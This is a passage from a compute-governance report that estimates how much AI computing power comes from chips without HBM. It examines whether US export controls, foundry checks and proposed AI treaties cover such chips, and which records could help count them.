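| HBM-free growth, 2027 and 2028 | 1.7, then 1.7 | 4, then 2 | 6, then 3 |
| HBM output in 2028 (million H100e) | 327 | 188 | 97 |
| HBM-free output in 2028 (million H100e) | 1.9 | 5.2 | 11.7 |
| Outside share of output in 2027 | 1.1% | 3.4% | 6.7% |
| Outside share of output in 2028 | 0.6% | 2.7% | 10.7% |
| Outside share of stock at end of 2028 | 0.8% | 2.7% | 7.6% |

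In the middle scenario, the share peaks in 2027 and then falls, even though HBM-free output doubles in 2028. The high scenario is possible but needs several unlikely things to happen together. All three scenarios exclude GeForce cards.

To find which assumption matters most, the next table changes one at a time and keeps the others at their middle values.

| Assumption changed | Range tried | Outside share of output in 2028 |
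|---|---|---|
| HBM-free output in 2026 | 0.2–1.5 million H100e | 0.8–6.0% |
| HBM-free growth over two years | 2.9–18-fold | 1.0–5.9% |
| HBM growth per year | 3.3–1.8-fold | 1.6–5.1% |

The starting level seems to matter slightly more than growth, but their effects overlap. If Nvidia finished a million LPUs in 2026 instead of half a million, output could not then grow eightfold, because Samsung's wafer supply would limit it to the same total. Both rows mostly reflect uncertainty about how many LPUs Samsung makes and Nvidia sells. In the middle scenario for 2028, LPUs supply about 4 million of the 5.2 million H100e. Without them, the share would be 0.6%.

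Reaching 10% of output in 2028 with LPUs alone would be very difficult if compute from HBM chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year. That share would be 21 million H100e, which would take about 79,000 Samsung wafers a month. GDDR7 prefill chips worth 4 H100e each could supply the same amount from 140,000 TSMC wafers a year, about 7% of TSMC's 3 nm capacity in mid-2026. They would also need about 670,000 TB of GDDR7, equal to more than a quarter of the capacity of the HBM sold in 2025. A new GDDR chip with up-to-date arithmetic would therefore be the most important development to watch, and orders for that much GDDR7 would be hard to hide because it is in such short supply.

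## Legal texts and treaty proposals: whether they cover these chips

American export controls contain the most detailed legal definition of an AI chip so far, based on arithmetic speed, die area, memory bandwidth and transistor count. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes these rules, also controls HBM as a separate product. The HBM control doesn't affect chips built without HBM, but the limits on arithmetic speed cover most of them.

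### Speed and density

Entry 3A090 on the American control list covers advanced chips. Its wording in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) uses total processing performance (TPP, trillions of operations per second × bit length) and performance density (TPP per mm² of logic die), the same two measures as AI 2027's definition.

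Speed here means peak dense arithmetic. A chip that works at several bit lengths is rated at the one that gives the highest TPP. The stricter part of the entry, 3A090.a, covers any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, which is about 0.30 H100e for a chip rated at 8 bits. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their density is at least 5.92. Another part, 3A090.b, covers somewhat less dense chips.

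The sums for four HBM-free products are:

- L40S: 733 × 8 = 5,864, and 5,864 ÷ 608.5 = 9.6
- RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition: about 960 × 8 = 7,680, and 7,680 ÷ 750 = 10.2
- Groq 3 LPU: 1,200 × 8 = 9,600, and 9,600 ÷ 858 = 11.2
- Cerebras WSE-3: 15,625 × 16 = 250,000, and 250,000 ÷ 46,225 = 5.4

All four have a TPP above 4,800, so 3A090.a covers them. A rule based on density alone would have put the WSE-3, the fastest of them, in the weaker category. Meta's second MTIA chip has a TPP of 2,832, but its density of 6.7 is high enough for 3A090.a. Each processor on Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo has a TPP of about 1,120, below every TPP threshold in the entry.

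BIS's first version of 3A090, from October 2022, also limited coverage to chips that could connect to other chips at 600 GB/s or more. It would not have covered the L40S, which connects at 64 GB/s. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) records that BIS replaced those criteria with simpler ones a year later, after learning that chips outside them were nearly as useful for training. A treaty that defined AI chips partly by their connection speed would again leave out GDDR cards.

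### Why a limit on DRAM bandwidth misses SRAM

Arithmetic speed is a poor guide to decode speed, and Nvidia took advantage of this with the H20, a chip for China with a total processing performance (TPP) just under 2,400 but fast HBM. In April 2025 the US government began requiring licences for the H20 and for chips with equivalent memory or interconnect bandwidth, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Expected to Launch RTX PRO 6000 Special Edition* (2025).

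A later rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), uses memory bandwidth to decide which licence applications for China are reviewed case by case. Since January 2026, exports from the United States have qualified for this review if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and "total DRAM bandwidth" below 6,500 GB/s. The rest face a presumption of denial. The definition of DRAM bandwidth includes HBM and GDDR, and it also covers LPDDR, which is a type of DRAM, but not SRAM.

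| Chip | TPP | DRAM bandwidth (GB/s) | Interconnect, both directions (GB/s) | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | 5,864 | 864 | 64 | Yes |
| RTX PRO 6000 Server Edition | about 7,700 | 1,597 | 128 | Yes |
| Groq 3 LPU | 9,600 | none directly attached | about 2,700 | Yes |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 250,000 | none directly attached | up to 300 | No |
| **Nvidia H100** | 15,832 | 3,350 | about 1,000 | Yes |

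The memory bandwidth limit counts only DRAM, so it misses chips that use SRAM. The LPU can read its SRAM at 150,000 GB/s, 23 times the limit, but none of that bandwidth counts. The WSE-3 exceeds only the separate limit on arithmetic speed, which the LPU does not exceed. Exporters have to report interconnect bandwidth, but the January rule sets no maximum for it. A maximum near the H100's level would cover the LPU but miss the other three chips.

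Adding SRAM bandwidth to the existing sum wouldn't work, because an H100's cores can read about 30,000 GB/s from their own SRAM. A separate SRAM bandwidth limit of, say, 100,000 GB/s per chip would cover the LPU but not the H100.

To get a licence for a chip below both limits, exporters also have to show that American customers won't face delays, that the exports won't take foundry capacity from those customers, and that shipments of the product to China won't exceed half of those to the United States. The rule's summary restricts the policy to chips that were on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, which would exclude the newer LPU, but the operative text doesn't repeat that condition.

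The accompanying 25% tariff covers HBM-free chips even less well. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* lists one of the tariff's performance ranges as a TPP of 14,000 to 17,500, and none of the four HBM-free products falls within it.

### The rules in force in late 2026

BIS changed the system again on 19 November with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule formally repeals the Biden administration's worldwide licensing scheme, which BIS had never enforced. Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company and the exporter meets reporting requirements.

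Advanced chips for the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies already required a licence, as CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. The November rule also controls chips that such companies rent. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP in one data centre or several linked ones. That equals 758 H100s, about 2,050 L40S cards, 1,560 RTX PRO 6000 cards, 1,250 LPUs (five LPX racks) or 48 Cerebras wafers. The 48 wafers reach the threshold while supplying only about 380 H100e, because they are as fast at 16 bits as at 8, which gives them a high TPP.

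Two exemptions matter for HBM-free chips. The rental rule excludes commercial recommender systems, which Meta designed its LPDDR chips to run. 3A090 excludes any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker doesn't design or market for data centres. Because the rental rule counts only 3A090 chips and products containing them, a data centre full of exempt workstation cards would apparently never reach 12 million.

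### What a foundry can check

A foundry often can't tell how fast a customer's chip will be. BIS explained in January 2025 that contracts may prevent a foundry from analysing the design file, and that the file may not reveal the performance anyway. But the foundry knows which process it is using, and it and the company that packages the chip can together work out the number of transistors.

BIS therefore requires foundries and packagers to presume that chips made at 16/14 nm or below are AI chips for data centres. An approved designer can overcome the presumption by attesting to the chip's speed and density. Otherwise, the foundry or an approved packager can attest that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. For a chip without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029, with no figure given for 2028.

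The LPU, with 98 billion transistors, and the WSE-3, with 4 trillion, both exceed even the higher limit. But a chip with 40 billion transistors and the LPU's density and speed per transistor would have a die of about 350 mm² and a TPP of about 3,900. Its performance density would still be 11.2, so it would fall under 3A090.a even though its transistor count could be used to show that it didn't.

An older warning sign depended even more on HBM. BIS had told foundries to investigate chips that had both HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, so the LPU would not have triggered it. In November 2026 BIS narrowed the transistor-count routes for some designers it hasn't approved or authorised. Designers based in Taiwan and many allied countries can still qualify as authorised if they agree to report information through the foundry. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer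 Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gives them until the end of December to apply for the approval they need to keep that status.

### Controlling HBM as an input

BIS first controlled HBM itself in December 2024, through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The control applies to DRAM with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre of its package or stack. Each HBM stack in a B300 supplies 1,000 GB/s and exceeds that threshold several times over. The control does not cover a GDDR7 chip with 128 GB/s, because its package is larger than 128 mm² and it therefore has less than 1 GB/s per square millimetre.

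The HBM control can stop a Chinese company from buying memory for a large Ascend processor, but not from using GDDR or LPDDR, or from making a chip that relies on SRAM. Huawei's Atlas card, Cambricon's MLU370 and Moore Threads's MTT S4000 all use memory that the control doesn't cover, though limits on foundries and manufacturing equipment still affect them.

The legal definition may cover stacked LPDDR, because it includes any DRAM above the bandwidth density limit, whether or not the memory follows the industry standard for HBM. The dense vertical connections planned for Qualcomm's AI250 could put its memory over the limit. The control would then apply to the stacks when a supplier exports them separately, but not once they are inside a package whose main function is processing.

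### GDDR cards for China

The April 2025 export restrictions led Nvidia towards a chip without HBM. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* describes the card that became the RTX PRO 6000D, with GDDR7, no CoWoS and an expected price of $6,500 to $8,000, compared with $10,000 to $12,000 for the H20.

Published bandwidth figures for the RTX 6000D differ. Tom's Hardware's *Why nobody is buying Nvidia 6000D in China* gives 1,398 GB/s, just under a reported export limit of 1.4 TB/s. Club386's *Nvidia RTX 6000D teardown shows 84GB VRAM using 3GB memory chips* gives 1,570 GB/s. Either is possible on the card's 448-bit bus, which carries about 1,400 GB/s with memory running at 25 Gbps, as in the ordinary Server Edition, and 1,568 GB/s at 28 Gbps, as in the Workstation Edition. The lower figure is more plausible because Nvidia designed the card to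 meet the limit.

Reducing the memory wasn't enough to let Nvidia sell the 6000D without a licence. According to the teardown, the card has 77% of the Workstation Edition's ordinary 32-bit speed. Reducing the 8-bit speed by the same proportion would give a TPP of about 6,200, so Nvidia must have limited the AI arithmetic further if it meant to avoid needing a licence. With a 750 mm² die, a card marketed for data centres needs a TPP below 2,400 to avoid 3A090 altogether. A workstation card can go up to 4,800, so marketing the same chip for workstations doubles the speed that Nvidia can sell freely.

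American rules allowed Nvidia to sell the 6000D in China, but Chinese customers showed little interest, partly because a gaming card available on the grey market reportedly cost half as much and ran inference faster. In September 2025, a ban by Chinese regulators cut off much of the 6000D's market. Axios' *Nvidia shares fall on report of growing pushback from China* (2025) reported that the ban covered Nvidia's other AI chips as well as this one.

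Demand had returned by October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China’s tech giants drop $35 billion on export-compliant Nvidia RTX Pro 5500* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered 3 million RTX Pro 5500 workstation cards, which probably use GDDR7 like the rest of the RTX Pro line. Either Beijing had relaxed its ban or the ban did not cover this card. Nvidia could reportedly fill only 10% of the orders. By November, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* reported orders worth twice as much, of which Nvidia could fill only 1%.

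Orders are a very poor measure of supply. An order of $70 billion would buy 6 million cards at about $11,700 each, but only 1% of them, or 60,000, are deliverable. If the cards rely on the workstation exemption, each supplies less than 0.30 H100e. The full order would then supply at most 1.8 million H100e, nearly three times the central estimate for all HBM-free output in 2026, but the deliverable cards would supply only about 18,000.

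Chinese purchases could still be large. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI companies buy 1 million Nvidia GPUs in a single year* attributes part of the total to chips that comply with export rules. If most of the million were GDDR cards, the earlier central estimate of 670,000 worldwide in 2026 would be too low, though the high case of 1.8 million would still hold. Renting GPUs overseas instead is also getting harder. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reports that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners face a quota of 51% non-Chinese business.

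### Chips and clusters in proposed agreements

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require countries to put every "covered chip cluster" under monitoring. A cluster is covered if its chips have more combined computing power than 16 H100s and are either in the same place, connected by fast enough links, or working together over a network.

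The draft defines AI chips broadly and doesn't mention HBM, so it covers all four HBM-free products. About 44 L40S cards, 33 RTX PRO 6000 cards or 27 LPUs would exceed the threshold. One WSE-3 is equivalent to 15.8 H100s at 16-bit precision, just under the threshold, so two would exceed it.

A threshold based on arithmetic performance still allows a lot of memory. Forty L40S cards in four servers stay below a threshold of 16 H100s in arithmetic performance but hold 1.9 TB of memory, enough for a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits. Sixteen H100s hold only 1.3 TB. The L40S cards would run such a model slowly, so their memory capacity matters more for continuing to run a banned model than for training one.

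Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes monitoring specialised machine-learning chips but not consumer devices. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights for inspectors. Inspectors would also track the chip supply so that nobody could collect a large number of unmonitored chips. The proposal would presumably cover an RTX PRO 6000 in a server but not an RTX 5090, although both use the GB202 die.

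Snapshots would also be harder to use with SRAM chips. With Cerebras's weight streaming, a snapshot of the wafer would capture only part of the model, so monitoring would have to include the external memory system.

Thresholds can also be much higher. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required reports on clusters of machines in one data centre with links above 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At dense 8-bit speed, reaching that capacity takes about 50,000 H100s, 104,000 RTX PRO 6000 cards, 318 LPX racks or 6,400 wafers. A treaty could copy this definition. It would cover HBM-free clusters in principle, but very few, if any, would be large enough.

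### Records that would help

None of these definitions establishes how many covered chips exist. If countries declared their chips and inspectors checked the total against HBM and CoWoS records, the check would miss undeclared chips that use neither.

Production figures by product from just two foundries, Samsung and TSMC, would supply most of the missing data on Groq and Cerebras. BIS already receives some information about authorised designers through foundries. But an approved designer such as Nvidia can instead clear its chips with a datasheet, so these reports do not provide a count of Nvidia's output.

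GDDR cards require more than foundry records, because one GB202 die can go into a gaming card or a professional one. Memory sales would help separate them. If every die went into either a 96 GB RTX PRO 6000 or a 32 GB RTX 5090, then

professional cards = (total GDDR7 in GB − 32 × number of dies) ÷ 64

With 2 million dies and 96 million GB, the answer is 500,000. But if the memory figure is 5% too high, the answer is 15% too high. Real product lines also include cards with other amounts of memory, and many professional cards are for design or film work. Inspectors would need server makers' shipment records to learn which cards went to data centres.

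Memory makers' financial results won't provide this. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Blocks NVIDIA RTX Pro 6000D* cites a report that Samsung supplied most of the card's GDDR7, but that the amounts were too small to affect its profits much. LPDDR used in accelerators is even harder to detect in those results. Humain's largest plausible order of AI200 cards would use 96,000 TB, about 1% of the memory in a year's worth of phones. HBM has almost no use outside AI and high-performance computing, so a missing shipment is much easier to interpret.

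### Do slow or poorly linked chips matter?

An agreement's supporters could reply that HBM-free chips are too slow, or too poorly connected, to create the dangers they want to prevent. The strength of this reply depends on the training limit. A cluster of 2,000 RTX PRO 6000 cards, about 980 H100e, running at 40% of its 16-bit peak would complete 10²⁴ operations in about 30 days, and the cards would draw at most 1.2 MW. One training batch could also keep a cluster of that size busy despite slow links. The same cluster would need more than eight years to complete 10²⁶ operations.

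The reply is therefore strong for an agreement aimed only at the largest training runs, but weak for one with a limit as low as 10²⁴. It is also weaker for inference and reinforcement learning, because LPUs, though unsuitable for pretraining, have fast links and could run a prohibited model very quickly.

A cluster of 2,000 cards could also be hidden if its chips used HBM. Epoch AI's first estimate of Amazon's chips was wrong by about 0.7 million H100e, more than 700 times the size of this cluster. Better GDDR records would improve the estimate of the world total, but finding one small cluster, with or without HBM, would require inspections, customer records or intelligence about particular sites.
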